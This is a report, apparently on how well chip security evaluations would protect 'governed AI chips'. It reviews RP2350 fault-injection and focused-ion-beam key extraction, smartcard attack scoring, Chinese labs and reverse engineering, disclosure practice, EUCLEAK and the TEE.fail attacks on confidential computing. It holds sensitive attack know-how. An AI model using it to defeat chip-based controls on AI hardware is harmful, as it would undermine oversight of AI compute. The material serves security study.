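| Aedan Cullen | Interrupts power to the antifuse memory | Turns debugging back on and reads the secret | Small modification |
| Marius Muench, University of Birmingham | Skips one instruction with a voltage pulse | Runs unsigned code | None |
| Kévin Courdesses | Fires a laser during the signature check | Runs unsigned firmware | Opens the back of the package |
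| Hextree | Skips two instructions with electromagnetic pulses | Reads memory that should be locked | None |
| IOActive | Images the antifuses with an ion beam | Reads stored bits in combined pairs | Destroys the chip |

Cullen's attack exploited a power check in the RP2350. As the chip starts, it reads its security settings from the antifuses, and it also reads a known word to confirm that the memory has power. If the power fails just after that check, the memory keeps returning the known word. The chip then uses this word as its settings, and the word's bits happened to turn debugging on. Copying the attack took some effort even with Cullen's method public. Bits and Bytes Security's *Reproducing the RP2350 OTP Power Glitch Attack* (2026) describes the pitfalls that one outsider met.

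Muench attacked the code that restarts the chip. Its designers had hardened the part that receives the command, but the part that carries it out did not check its input. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Security through Transparency* that the glitch detectors did not stop him because they were calibrated for the chip's normal clock speed, and this code runs at a slower one. Muench said the attack took several months and involved many dead ends.

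The flaw was probably not unusual. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says that in simulations, 20 lines of code can easily contain 20 places where a fault would help an attacker. Keysight has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells tools for finding such places, but TROPIC01 had a similar weakness.

Courdesses built his own laser system on a limited budget and ground away part of the package to reach the back of the die. His laser pulse made the chip check the signature of a legitimate program and then run a different one. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses so localised that the glitch detectors did not detect them. Hextree also tested the detectors against voltage pulses, and even at the highest sensitivity the detectors missed enough of them to make an attack feasible.

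Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors and the cost of a laser attack. About a year after launch, it replaced the chip with a revised version, A4. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* reports that changes to some of the wiring layers, which include the start-up code, stopped every attack except IOActive's.

A second contest, which began in July 2025, offers $20,000 for a side-channel attack on the chip's decryption code. Nobody had won after almost six months. Raspberry Pi then removed one layer of protection to make the target easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). The lack of an early winner is encouraging but weak evidence of security, because $20,000 pays for very little of a specialist team's time.

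### Reading the antifuses

IOActive's entry was the only one of the five that used a FIB, and it is the most relevant to governed AI chips, since several designs would store keys in antifuses. It did not quite meet the challenge's rules, because it reads the memory directly and never runs unsigned code. Raspberry Pi wrote that the firm had "(almost)" demonstrated the extraction.

Each antifuse on the RP2350 is a transistor with a very thin insulating layer. Programming a one punches a hole through this layer, and an intact layer represents a zero. The hole is too small to see in a scanning electron microscope. Synopsys, which designed the memory, advertised that reading even a few bits by physical attack was "virtually impossible", and Skorobogatov had made a similar assessment.

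Earlier ways of reading the bits stored in antifuses were slow and expensive. A transmission electron microscope can show the hole in a programmed antifuse's gate dielectric, but one commercial laboratory quoted just over $3,000 per specimen, each containing one bit or a few adjacent bits. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, estimate that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost over half a million dollars. Touching each cell with a nanoprobe would be cheaper, but the operator would still have to measure one bit at a time.

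The team instead used passive voltage contrast, a standard failure-analysis technique. They opened the package, polished the die down to its lowest metal layer and removed the rest of that layer with a focused ion beam. They then scanned the exposed contacts with a weak ion beam, which deposits positive charge. A contact looks bright if its cell is programmed, because the charge leaks away through the hole, and dark if it isn't, because the charge builds up. An ordinary scanning electron microscope shows no difference, because its negative beam switches the transistors off.

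To find out which contact held which bit, the team programmed blank chips with known patterns and compared the images. This took two chips and about three days. The team estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to reverse-engineer the chip and develop the attack, then one to two days for each further chip. Most of the time per chip goes on preparing the sample, and reading a key then takes a few hours in the FIB. In one test, the team read 2,048 pairs of bits in about an hour, excluding preparation. The estimate is believable because the team reported the attack to Raspberry Pi in September 2024, within two months of the chip's launch.

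The machine was an FEI Strata 235, which combines a focused ion beam (FIB) with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). Such instruments cost several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run. But the University of Washington rents a FIB to commercial users for $200 an hour and charges another $165 an hour for staff assistance, so eight hours with help would cost $2,920. Raspberry Pi described the attack as painstaking and possible only "at significant expense", while IOActive called it well within reach. Both companies had a commercial interest in how the attack was described, but the rental price supports IOActive's view, at least for a key that protects a valuable product.

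The attack's main limit is that two cells share each contact, so a bright contact shows only that at least one of the two bits is a one. The simple form of the attack therefore reads pairs of rows combined, but it reveals the whole key if the neighbouring row is blank. Zonenberg and colleagues think blank neighbouring rows are likely on many real RP2350s, because the chip sets access permissions for a whole page of memory at a time, and a page may well hold only one key.

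They also suggest that an attacker could guess any bits that remained unclear, but this would work only if the neighbouring row contained little data or predictable data. If a random 128-bit key shared its contacts with equally random bits, a quarter of the contacts would be dark on average, which would identify 32 bits of the key as zeros. Each of the other 96 bits would have a two-thirds chance of being a one. Roughly 2⁸⁸ likely keys would remain, far too many for an ordinary attacker to try.

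Users can exploit this limit by storing the opposite of each key bit in the neighbouring cell, so that every contact looks bright. IOActive expected an attacker could overcome this defence by using the FIB to cut or ground the wires that control the neighbouring row, but had not tested the idea. Raspberry Pi recommends spreading a secret over a larger block of such pairs, so that an attacker must separate many more of them.

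A protective mesh over the die does little against this attack, because the attacker strips it away and never has to run the chip. Sensors on the chip would not respond, but an enclosure with its own power supply could still erase the key first.

IOActive says the physics applies to many antifuse memories, including at other process nodes. But it had tested only one design, at 40 nm, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on the much smaller structures of an AI chip.

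### The attack on the European scale

The scale that evaluators use for smartcards gives a rough idea of how IOActive's attack on the RP2350 compares with the attacks a certified chip must resist. The RP2350 is not a smartcard chip, and an evaluator might choose some entries differently.

| Factor | Reason for the entry | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One to two weeks to develop; one to two days to repeat | 3 | 4 |
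| Expertise | Operating a FIB counts as expert | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge | Public documents name the memory design | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than ten chips | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | A high-end FIB is bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| Open samples | Anyone can buy and program blank chips | 0 | Not allowed |
| Subtotal | | 13 | 14 |

The total is 27, below the 31 that a chip needs to count as resistant to high attack potential. A smartcard chip with this weakness would fail at AVA_VAN.5 but pass one level lower, where the threshold is 25.

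The result depends heavily on the FIB. A low-end FIB counts only as specialised equipment, and an evaluator might also lower the class because the machine is easy to rent. Other assumptions change the total too:

| Assumption | Total | Resists attackers with |
|---|---|---|
| High-end FIB | 27 | Moderate attack potential |
| High-end FIB, and development needs experts in two fields | 29 | Moderate attack potential |
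| Low-end FIB | 23 | Enhanced-basic attack potential |
| Low-end FIB, and all chips share one key | 11 | No rating |

With the low-end machine, equipment adds three points for identification and four for exploitation, two fewer in each case. An evaluator could restore the higher score by treating the FIB and the sample-preparation equipment as clearly different specialised benches. If every chip shared the same key, the attack would score no exploitation points.

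The public sale of blank chips also lowers the score. The maker of a governed AI chip could program every antifuse itself and never release a chip with known contents. If chips with known contents were tightly controlled, an attacker's use of them could add five points, raising the original total from 27 to 32. But evaluators normally score the attack both with and without such chips and keep the lower score, so controlling them would help a maker only if the memory's layout was also hard to work out another way.

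### What has become cheap, and what has not

Low-end fault-injection equipment has become much cheaper. *Hackers hope to democratize laser based processor hacking* describes plans for the RayV Lite, a laser bench made from 3D-printed parts, a laser pen and a Raspberry Pi. The security firm Fraktal published plans for another laser rig that costs under €500 to build, according to *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection*. For voltage pulses, *Matthias Kesenheimer's PicoGlitcher* presents a tool whose parts cost less than $33.

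| Equipment | Professional price | Cheap alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage bench | Up to €10,000 | PicoGlitcher, under $33 |
| Laser bench | Up to $150,000 | RayV Lite, about $500; Fraktal's rig, under €500 |
| FIB | Several hundred thousand dollars | Rental, from about $200 an hour |

Fraktal compared its rig with laboratory equipment worth hundreds of thousands of euros. This exaggerates the saving, because less advanced but effective laser equipment costs as little as $10,000, according to Tom's Hardware. A cheap rig also can't match the precision of a professional one, and even with a professional laser it is hard to hit a single transistor on an advanced chip.

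Finding an attack still takes a lot of work. Muench's voltage pulse needed no expensive laser, but he spent months working out where to use it. The Donjon took about a month to break TROPIC01's signature check, even with a professional laser, the source code and help from the manufacturer. Once the timing and position are known, another person can repeat such an attack in hours or less, and cheap equipment lets many more people do so.

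Preparing a die also takes skill that downloadable plans for a laser don't provide. The Donjon accidentally chipped the silicon of one TROPIC01 while opening it. When IOActive tried a different way of removing layers, the process set every antifuse in the memory to one, erasing the data IOActive wanted to read. Such an accident costs about a dollar on an RP2350 but would cost thousands of times as much on an AI chip, and any unique key the chip held would be lost.

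Reverse engineering a chip still takes a lot of work. IOActive could read the RP2350's keys without understanding most of the chip, because memory has a regular pattern that is easy to recognise and the keys were stored unencrypted. The firm advises designers to encrypt the memory's contents with a circuit built from ordinary logic gates. An attacker who had read every antifuse would still have to find that circuit among millions of similar gates and work out what it does.

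## What evaluation capability does China have?

China has licensed security laboratories, vendors of equipment for attacking chips, and a reverse-engineering company, Cellixsoft of Beijing, that reports more than 1,000 employees. Chinese companies that can no longer buy chip images from TechInsights have a domestic supplier. Reverse engineering is the best documented of China's capabilities. Cellixsoft has itemised a job in which about 80 engineers turned a chip into a netlist in five weeks. There is much less evidence on how well Chinese laboratories can attack a chip with built-in defences, and much of it consists of accreditations and equipment lists.

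### Chinese certificates and the laboratories behind them

China has its own version of the Common Criteria, the national standard GB/T 18336, which corresponds to ISO/IEC 15408. GB/T 22186 adds requirements for smartcard chips with a processor. *CC 体系下的芯片与零部件安全测试与整车信息安全合规协同* (Bai, 2025), a presentation by the private Beijing laboratory DPLSLab on testing chips and car parts, describes how products are certified. The maker sends samples to a testing laboratory such as DPLSLab. A separate certification body, CCRC, assesses the maker's quality system and continues its checks after issuing the certificate. The maker also submits much the same documents as in Europe, including the design, the implementation and a vulnerability analysis.

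Bai puts the cost of an evaluation under the Chinese standards at RMB 200,000–500,000 (about US$28,000–70,000), compared with more than RMB 1 million for an international one. Testing for a new customer or product can be expected to take more than six months. Certificates run from EAL1 to EAL5+. The plus sign means the product met some requirements above its level but does not show which ones, so nobody can tell from the label whether a Chinese EAL5+ chip faced attacks as demanding as those at AVA_VAN.5.

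The scheme already has a category for driver-assistance chips, which are closer to AI accelerators than smartcards are, but this does not mean a laboratory has opened such a chip and attacked the die. CNITSEC, the state's own evaluation centre, is a separate organisation, so a private laboratory's slides are not evidence of what CNITSEC owns or can do.

Products that contain cryptography go through a different system. The state's Commercial Cryptography Testing Centre issues the certificates and can itself test 28 product categories. Bai counts six other authorised laboratories, including Shenzhen Dingxuan, and one for the car industry that handles two categories. NIST, by contrast, leaves the testing to commercial laboratories.

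Some Chinese laboratories also have foreign approvals, several from the industry body GlobalPlatform. GlobalPlatform (2025) accredited the Bank Card Test Center (BCTC) to evaluate trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that run sensitive code apart from the main operating system. GlobalPlatform (2019) gave DPLSLab a two-year accreditation for the same work, and GlobalPlatform has since accredited it again. According to Bai, these evaluations are set at about EAL2+, so the accreditations are poor evidence that either laboratory can probe or rewire a die.

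CTTL Terminal Labs is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The lab announced that GlobalPlatform had authorised it to use SESIP, a simplified form of the Common Criteria for connected devices. In December 2023 it helped a chip from the Chinese designer Sanechips pass PSA Level 2, a security scheme for connected devices. The scheme examines eight capabilities, including secure boot, secure storage and firmware updates, all of which a governed AI chip would need.

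### Chinese chips in European laboratories

Chinese makers that want an international certificate often go to a European laboratory. CEC Huada, a Beijing chip designer, sent its CIU9872B secure chip to SGS Brightsight in Delft, according to TrustCB's *Certification Report Secure Chip CIU9872B_01 V1.0 with IC Dedicated Software V1.0*. The Spanish firm Applus+ evaluated a chip that Datang Microelectronics designed and SMIC manufactured in Beijing, according to the *IC Security Evaluation Certificate* (2020) from the payment-card body EMVCo. EMVCo's *Development / Production Site Attestation Letter* (2025) lists Brightsight, Applus+ and the American company UL for the card maker Chutian Dragon's sites in Beijing and Dongguan.

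Three cases don't prove that no Chinese laboratory has EMVCo's approval for this work. Even if none does, the reason could be commercial, since a European bank may prefer a laboratory it knows.

China also gains knowledge from these evaluations. When a chip fails or barely passes, its maker presumably learns which attack caused the trouble and then has to design against it. Some of the testing may happen in China, where Brightsight has laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. Applus+ has a Shanghai subsidiary that GlobalPlatform (2024) listed as a qualified laboratory until April 2025. The qualification doesn't show whether anyone there does invasive work, but such laboratories are an obvious place to find people who know European methods.

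### DPLSLab and its benches

DPLSLab advertises its private ownership as a sign of independence. Bai says the core staff have doctorates and master's degrees, and that some studied abroad, but gives no headcount. The company works for banks, transport and power companies, broadcasters, universities and public-security bodies. Its public-security customers are not evidence of offensive work, because police forces also buy cards, locks and terminals that need testing.

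The company also sells equipment, and its catalogue is the most specific public description of a Chinese laboratory's tools in this field.

| Equipment | Published features |
|---|---|
| Side-channel bench | Supports Chinese national ciphers; add-ons for deep learning and for measuring at a distance |
| Laser bench | Several wavelengths; adjustable pulse length and energy |
| Electromagnetic bench | Pulses as short as 10 nanoseconds |
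| Voltage bench | Pulses as short as 4 nanoseconds |
| Combined fault bench | Several kinds of fault in one attack; infrared view into the chip |
| Laser opener and laser cutter | Opens packages; cuts with infrared, green or ultraviolet light |
| X-ray machine | Inspects a chip without damaging it |

With these tools a laboratory could attempt most of the non-invasive and semi-invasive attacks in a smartcard evaluation. Like Fraunhofer AISEC's two-beam laser station, a bench that combines several kinds of fault is useful against chips that check their own computations. The catalogue lists the openers, cutters and X-ray machine as invasive equipment, but these only prepare or inspect a chip. DPLSLab does not advertise a probe station or a FIB, one of which it would need to read or rewire the circuit, or an electron microscope, which it would need to image the results of delayering.

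It may still own or rent them, since a catalogue lists only what a company sells. Contract laboratories in China, such as Wintech-Nano, have similar machines. Equipment lists can't show whether DPLSLab's evaluators know how to use a FIB against a defended chip.

DPLSLab's role in GlobalPlatform's expert groups is a better sign of skill. Bai says that the company sits on the working group for attack experts and drafts attack descriptions that GlobalPlatform's laboratories use. If so, Chinese and Western evaluators already share at least some attack methods for secure processors. That would be a modest precedent for rival states trying to agree on how to test governed AI chips.

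Bai also acknowledges that a hacker who specialises in one attack may go deeper into it than the industry's testing bodies do, and usually won't share the method. China's best attackers may therefore work outside its licensed laboratories, just as the people who broke the RP2350 mostly worked outside the certification system.

### GM/T 0008, the standard for security chips

The State Cryptography Administration's *Cryptography test criteria for security IC* (2012), usually called GM/T 0008, sets requirements for chips with cryptographic functions at each of three security levels. A Code of China catalogue entry still listed it as valid in December 2025. A companion, *Guideline for the mitigation of physical attacks against cryptographic modules*, followed in 2020.

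Level 3 is for chips that must work where nobody can guarantee their physical safety, such as an AI chip held by a hostile owner. The physical requirements rise steeply between levels.

| Threat or feature | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing attacks | No requirement | The time an operation takes has no obvious link with the key | The maker must also prove that the protection works |
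| Fault attacks | No requirement | The chip notices abnormal voltage, frequency or temperature and protects its keys | The chip also resists attacks with light |
| Destroying keys | No requirement | On an authorised command | The chip can also do it on its own initiative |

At Level 2, the maker explains its countermeasures against timing and fault attacks, and the chip must then pass a test of whether they work. At Level 3, the chip must also have an active shield, a protective layer that can detect tampering. The maker has to route all its own logic circuits together, which presumably makes it harder for an attacker to find a particular circuit. Other clauses cover power analysis and electromagnetic analysis.

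The standard is closer in form to FIPS 140 than to a European smartcard evaluation, because evaluators check the chip against a list of protections. But they examine the die, as smartcard evaluators do. A Level 3 certificate means that the chip has a shield and resists the kinds of attack in the standard. Because the standard has no points scale for attack potential, the certificate doesn't measure the resources a determined attacker would need.

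GM/T 0008 is also more dated, because JHAS keeps updating its catalogue. The Chinese standard has no separate clauses on circuit edit or microprobing, and an attacker with a FIB could avoid the shield it requires by working from the back of the die. Chinese laboratories are free to try this attack, and the better ones may do so routinely, but a chip could meet the shield requirement and still be vulnerable to it.

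The Chinese standard is stricter than the European method in one respect, because it requires a Level 3 chip to be able to destroy its keys, while the European method lets the maker choose the defences. Like a smartcard's sensors, key destruction helps only while the chip has power.

The Commercial Cryptography Testing Centre, five companies and five research bodies drafted GM/T 0008. The companies include CEC Huada and Datang, whose chips also went to European laboratories. The research bodies include Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University, Chengdu University of Information Technology and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen. So by 2012 Chinese academics knew enough about power analysis and laser attacks to help chip makers and the state's testers write rules on them. This collaboration resembles the shared team at Saint-Étienne in France.

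### Cellixsoft: from chip to netlist in five weeks

Universities also buy reverse engineering. In 2021 Zhengzhou University hired Cellixsoft to work out an existing chip's circuit so that the university could design a compatible chip. Cellixsoft's closing report, *项目实施报告* (2021), gives the project's staff, machines, timetable and costs in unusual detail.

The contract ran from 14 September to 20 October 2021. Technicians opened the package, removed the layers one by one and photographed each. The contract required even the thinnest wires to be at least ten pixels wide in the images. The timetable allowed two weeks for the images, a week and a half to extract a netlist, and half a week to arrange the netlist into a readable diagram with labelled functional blocks. The university received the images, netlist and diagram, along with 30 licences for the software needed to explore them.

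| Work | Engineers | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the chip | 1 | RMB 6,250 |
| Taking the images | 3 | RMB 12,500 |
| Stitching and aligning them | 15 | RMB 112,500 |
| Extracting the netlist | 30 | RMB 175,000 |
| Arranging it into a readable circuit | 30 | RMB 225,000 |

The job cost an estimated RMB 719,250 (about US$110,000), including equipment, software and rent. Labour made up three-quarters of that. The estimate assumes two and a half weeks of work from each engineer, or nearly four person-years in total.

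Equipment was a small part of the cost. Cellixsoft used two scanning electron microscopes, worth RMB 3 million each, an optical microscope, two etching machines and 75 ordinary desktop computers. Any of the larger university groups could afford similar equipment, but very few could assign 60 trained people to work on a netlist for several weeks. This difference in staffing may explain more of the gap between published research and commercial practice than differences in equipment do.

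The result is impressive compared with most academic work because a paying customer accepted this netlist as the basis for a new chip, but the netlist's accuracy is uncertain. Cellixsoft's automatic check of the electrical rules produced 281 errors and about 426,000 warnings, all of which its staff dismissed as harmless. Such a check finds an unconnected pin, but it would miss two wires that an engineer had swapped if both ended in plausible places.

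The chip was probably also much simpler than a modern processor. Nearly all the warnings concerned power connections, and judging by their number, the circuit had perhaps a few hundred thousand cells, far fewer than Bochum's 28 nm test chip. The report doesn't include the process node. However, a security module is a small part of an AI chip, and a module of a few hundred thousand cells would be a familiar amount of work for Cellixsoft if it could get clean images of every layer.

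In the same report, Cellixsoft said it had analysed more than 40,000 types of chip and could analyse chips at nodes as advanced as 5 nm, which it said put it ahead of competitors in China and abroad. In 2021, 5 nm was close to the leading edge. But the company's laboratory offers services ranging from teardowns and studies of manufacturing processes to failure analysis, and the 5 nm figure may apply only to the easier ones, such as measuring features on a few thin slices.

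Cellixsoft is highly profitable, earning money from this trade and from sidelines that include chip design and sales of its software. In 2025 it made a profit of RMB 128 million on revenue of RMB 248 million (about US$35 million), according to its *2025 年度报告摘要* (2026). Its revenue was about half of Wintech-Nano's. Three individuals own 91% of Cellixsoft, and Shenzhen Capital Group, an investment company, holds about 1%. Cellixsoft also describes itself as a contractor on one of the state's major research programmes.

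Cellixsoft has tried for years to sell shares on a larger market. It filed a draft prospectus for Shanghai's STAR Market in 2020 and another for Shenzhen in 2022, and in April 2026 it announced that it had begun preparing to list in Beijing. Companies seeking public investors have to publish accounts and name their owners, so outsiders can learn more about Cellixsoft than about most laboratories of its kind.

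Its customers include chip designers, research institutes, universities and intellectual-property firms, and it says it has done patent and copying analysis for more than half of the world's leading semiconductor companies. The services it describes do not include key extraction or fault injection, so a client who wanted to defeat a governed AI chip would have to get those elsewhere.

### The 2026 rules on copied designs

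China has since tightened the law on copying chips. The State Council's revised regulation on chip layouts took effect on 15 October 2026 and was the first systematic revision since 2001, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Revised Circuit Layout Design Regulations Cover Photonic and Quantum Integrated Circuits* (2026). Officials said rapid changes in chip technology had made the old rules outdated, Xinhua reported in *China issues revised regulation on protection of IC layout-designs* (2026).

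Copiers mainly risk financial penalties. Courts could already award compensation, but under the State Council's *集成电路布图设计保护条例* (2026), someone who deliberately copies a protected layout in a serious case may now have to pay one to five times the normal damages. Cui (2026), in *Latest Developments in China's Protection System for Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits*, a commentary published by China's intellectual-property office, expects this to be a real deterrent. Owners must also state which parts of a layout are original when they register it, which Cui thinks will make those parts easier to verify in a dispute.

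Reverse engineering remains legal under Article 37, which lets anyone copy a protected layout without permission or payment if the only purpose is to evaluate, analyse, research or teach. It also lets people use what they learn to create an original layout. Zhengzhou University's project would qualify if its engineers drew a new layout rather than tracing the old one. The regulation protects the physical arrangement of transistors and wires, and explicitly excludes ideas and methods of operation.

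The legal risk therefore falls mainly on a customer who manufactures a close copy. The regulation has no specific rule for a firm that does the analysis knowing what its customer intends, so Cellixsoft and its competitors may become more careful about whom they serve. They could also gain business, because an owner who suspects copying has to pay someone to open the rival's chip and show that it contains the protected layout.

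These rules would give a foreign maker of governed AI chips little protection against an attacker. The maker would have to register the layout in China within two years of the chip's first sale anywhere, and even then a Chinese firm could lawfully image and map the chip for analysis. Registration might slightly help the attacker, because the application must clearly show the parts that the maker says are original, and Article 50 allows the public to ask to see the drawings on paper. Only courts and other state bodies can see electronic copies. A prudent maker would leave its security module out of its description of the original parts.

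## What do laboratories publish, and what do they keep secret?

A laboratory that breaks a chip can tell the maker, the public, a paying customer, a government or nobody. Whom it tells depends mostly on who paid for the work and what secrecy agreements its staff have signed. Outsiders therefore learn only some of what laboratories can do, mostly from people who are free to talk.

### Coordinated disclosure

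Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker about a flaw privately, agree with it on a delay (commonly 90 days for software), and publish when the delay ends. This gives the maker time to prepare a fix and a reason to do so quickly.

Delaying publication until users are safe is harder with hardware, because a flaw in silicon stays in every chip already sold. The maker can correct the next version, as Raspberry Pi did about a year after launching the RP2350, but owners of older chips can only replace them or use them more carefully. Even when the flaw is in a chip's internal code, the maker may have blocked updates to stop attackers from installing their own code. A researcher might have to wait a decade for every user to be safe, but publishing sooner gives attackers a method that will work for years.

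In the three cases below, researchers published four to seven months after first warning a maker. Such a warning helps users less than one about a software flaw would, since there is often no patch to install. Users can still guard the device, switch off the vulnerable function or buy a different product next time.

### Secrecy by type of laboratory

| Laboratory | What it normally publishes | What it keeps back | Who decides |
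|---|---|---|---|
| University | Methods and results | Some chip images, and anything under a non-disclosure agreement | The researchers, within their agreements |
| Licensed evaluator | Very little; the certification scheme publishes a report on products that pass | Successful attacks, scores, products that fail | The maker and the certifier |
| Consultancy | Its own research, and tests that a client releases | Most paid tests | The client |
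| Teardown firm | Headline findings; subscribers get the rest | Private commissions | The firm or its customer |
| Failure-analysis laboratory | General descriptions of its techniques | Customers' faults, layouts and samples | The customer |
| Government laboratory | Usually nothing | Methods and targets | The state |

Licensed evaluators have the strictest duties of secrecy. Besides any non-disclosure agreement with the maker, they must follow the European Commission's EUCC regulation, which requires everyone in the scheme to protect business secrets and other confidential information. A laboratory working at the "high" level must show that it can protect this information before it is authorised. It must also keep every document from an evaluation for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn. Each laboratory thus builds up a private archive of attacks on named products, in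 addition to JHAS's restricted catalogue.

Consultancies have more freedom to publish work they start themselves, and a published attack is good advertising. They also reproduce other people's attacks. In late 2024, the hardware team at the British consultancy NCC Group was asked to reproduce EUCLEAK, the attack on Infineon chips described below. Kondziela (2025) published an account of the work, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, about a year later. During that year, at least one more team was working on the attack than the public record showed.

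### When a certified product proves vulnerable

Under the EUCC regulation, as adopted in 2024, the certificate holder, usually the chip's maker, does most of the work of handling flaws. The holder must publish a way for outsiders to report them. When it learns of a possible flaw, it must record the flaw, analyse its impact and warn the certificate holders of any other certified products built on the chip. The analysis includes an attack-potential score where applicable.

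If the flaw is too hard to exploit to count against the product, it is called residual. The certificate then stands, and the holder only has to watch for changes that would make the attack practical. If the flaw probably means the product no longer meets the terms of its certificate, the holder reports it to the certification body and proposes a remedy, which the body reviews. If a non-residual flaw has no remedy, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

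Few people receive details of how to exploit the flaw. The certifier reports the flaw to the national authority, which informs its counterparts and ENISA, but the certifier's report must leave out how to exploit it. When a certificate is withdrawn, its holder has to register a flaw only if it is both publicly known and fixed.

The regulation also allows a certifier to suspend a certificate, for example if the holder neglects its duties. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, or up to a year with extensions, and the holder must tell buyers the reasons, except for anything sensitive. ENISA publishes the status of every certificate, so outsiders can see that something went wrong. But it does not have to publish failed applications, so if a laboratory breaks a new chip and the maker quietly redesigns it, the public may never learn of the break.

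### Mifare Classic, 2008

The Mifare Classic is a contactless NXP chip that transport operators and building managers have used in many millions of cards. NXP kept the chip's cipher secret, but Karsten Nohl, then at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues worked it out, partly by polishing the chip down and photographing its layers. In March 2008 a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen, led by Bart Jacobs, showed that the card's protection was weak.

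Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) said in a press release that it had immediately told NXP and the Dutch government about its findings, in confidence. In June it sent NXP the paper it planned to publish in October. NXP went to court in early July, arguing that publication would help criminals break into secured systems and travel without paying. DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) reported that an NXP director complained that the article would appear before the company had had time to take extra security measures.

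The court in Arnhem ruled for the university on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* reports that the court decided a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judge would have restricted publication only for an "urgent and obvious threat to society", according to *NXP Lawsuit* (2008), a log kept by a research group at the University of Virginia. The court also found that the researchers had acted with due care. It blamed any damage on NXP's sale of a flawed chip, not the article, BBC News (2008) reported. The paper appeared that October.

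The ruling protected researchers who had no confidentiality agreement with NXP. An evaluator who found the same flaw under a non-disclosure agreement would have had a much weaker case. Courts elsewhere have also been less willing to allow publication. In 2013 the High Court in London temporarily barred researchers at Birmingham and Radboud universities from publishing a paper on a chip used in car immobilisers. The paper appeared two years later with one sentence removed.

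### EUCLEAK, 2024

The German chip maker Infineon supplies a library of cryptographic code with many of its security chips. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small French security company, found that the library leaked private keys through its timing.

To sign a message, the chip picks a secret random number *k*, uses it once and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the private key. Everyone can know the signature (*r* and *s*), the message's hash *h* and the constant *N*. Anyone who also learns *k* can therefore solve for *d*. Infineon's code computed the inverse of *k* with Euclid's algorithm, and the time for each step depended on the numbers involved. The code first disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random mask, but the mask was only 32 bits long. Roche recovered the disguised number from the timings, and from that *k* and the key.

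*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a non-invasive attack. The attacker has to open the product's casing, hold an electromagnetic probe over the chip's unopened package for a few minutes, and then run computations for between an hour and a day.

The vulnerable code had been through about 80 evaluations in 14 years, all at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. The evaluators could read the source code, which Roche had to reconstruct from measurements. They are unlikely to have known about the flaw and judged it too hard to exploit, because the attack would score too low on the smartcard points scale. Devising it would score about 14 points, for more than four months' work by an expert with specialised equipment. Repeating it would add 9, for less than a day's work by a proficient operator with the same class of equipment. The total of 23 is far below the 31 at which an attack counts as too hard at AVA_VAN.5.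 Even if both parts needed experts in several fields and repeating the attack took most of a week, it would score only 30.

A better explanation is that the laboratories shared a blind spot. Roche quotes an earlier academic paper that described the algorithm as safe in this setting because nobody had published an attack on it. Many of the 80 evaluations were renewals for the same chips, so there were far fewer than 80 fresh attempts. Some laboratory may still have found the flaw years earlier and told nobody.

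Roche warned Infineon and two manufacturers that used its chips, along with the French and German response teams, on 19 April 2024, and published on 3 September. Yubico, whose YubiKey login tokens contained the library, was already replacing it and released new firmware in May. But nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after sale. Yubico promised to consider replacements case by case, and individual customers reported refusals, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

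By late July Infineon had a working patch and offered Roche a chip to test. He declined because he could not check the repair properly without the source code, and left the checking to the licensed evaluators. His reason supports confidential testing, although such testing had missed the flaw.

Roche's conference talk *EUCLEAK* (2025) reports that Infineon had still made no public statement by March 2025. His slides list newer library versions for three of the four affected chip families, but none for the oldest, which includes the YubiKey's chip. Customers had to rely partly on the makers of finished products. For example, the Swiss storage company Swissbit published *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) about one of its login keys.

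Germany's BSI issued new certificates for three security modules with corrected software, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported. It also said German identity documents were safe because they did not combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's library. BSI (2026) has since issued an EUCC certificate at AVA_VAN.5 for a chip model that Roche lists as affected.

### TEE.fail, 2025

Confidential computing is meant to let customers process data on a server without trusting its operator. The processor encrypts data in memory and signs an attestation, a statement to the remote customer that the protection is on. On 28 October 2025, a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's, AMD's and Nvidia's versions.

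The researchers inserted a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so they could build a dictionary matching ciphertext to data and eventually reconstruct the key that Intel processors use to sign attestations. An attacker also has to control the operating system, which a server's owner can do. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up.

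The attack on Nvidia's protection did not require a GPU. Nvidia's attestation reports were not tied to a particular customer's virtual machine, so an attacker could use a valid report from someone else's GPU to present unprotected work as protected. The flaw affected the H100 and B100 generations (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

The TEE.Fail team told Intel in April, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. This gave the makers time to prepare a fix, but they mostly responded with explanations. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia said that physical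 controls reduce the risk. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD had responded the same way to two similar attacks earlier that autumn.

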